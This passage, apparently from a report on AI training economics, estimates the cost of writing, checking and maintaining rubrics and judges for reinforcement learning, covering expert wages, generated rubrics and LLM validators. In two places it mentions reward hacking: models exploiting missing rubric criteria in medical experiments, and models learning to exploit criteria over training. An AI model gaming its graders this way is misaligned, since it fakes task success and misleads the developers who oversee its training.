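Human labor is expensive compared with the other costs. Mang and colleagues paid their PhD student annotators $27.50 an hour. If checking one vulnerability checklist against the code and the fix takes ten minutes, checking all 15,594 would take about 2,600 hours and cost about $71,000 at that wage, more than 90 times the assumed cost of training. Checking a random sample of 2% would cost about $1,430. Security specialists would probably charge more.

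Writing criteria takes longer than checking them, which limits the size of expert-written collections. RubricBench, one of the datasets that Yazdani and colleagues use, has human-annotated rubrics for 1,147 prompts. Their two largest collections of generated rubrics cover more than 29,000 prompts each. Generated rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, so it often makes sense to generate the criteria and have experts check a sample.

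Xie and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to check 51,583 of their generated rubric items, and it rated 98% as valid. With 7.5 items per problem and independent errors, about 14% of rubrics would contain an invalid item. The true share could be higher, because two of the researchers checked 100 items and their ratings matched Gemini's on only 92%. The review also covered only existing items, so it couldn't find missing criteria, which models exploited in the medical experiments.

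A taxonomy such as CWE needs no new criteria, but someone has to decide which alternative labels are acceptable. Developers can reduce this work by reviewing only the cases where the label check and a judge of causes disagree. Based on the percentages Li and colleagues give for their sample, that would be about 17 of 400 responses, or just under three hours of work at ten minutes each.

### What gets cheaper over time

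Cheaper models reduce the cost of writing criteria and judging responses. A developer can use a different model for each task, so one cost can fall without the other. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends using a strong model to write the rubrics once and a cheaper model to judge responses at every training step.

Upkeep may not get cheaper as quickly. A judge of fixed ability costs less each year, but a developer who trains stronger models may need a stronger judge to catch subtler errors. The developer also has to revise the criteria as the model learns to exploit them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) automates this by training a rubric writer alongside the model, which added 78% to training time. Most of the added time came from extra judge calls, so faster or cheaper judges would reduce this overhead.

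The cost of human checking depends on wages and on how long a person needs to follow an argument. Better tools can shorten the work, but longer and more sophisticated responses take more time to check. Token prices also don't affect the cost of slow software tests, because the grader still has to run the code.
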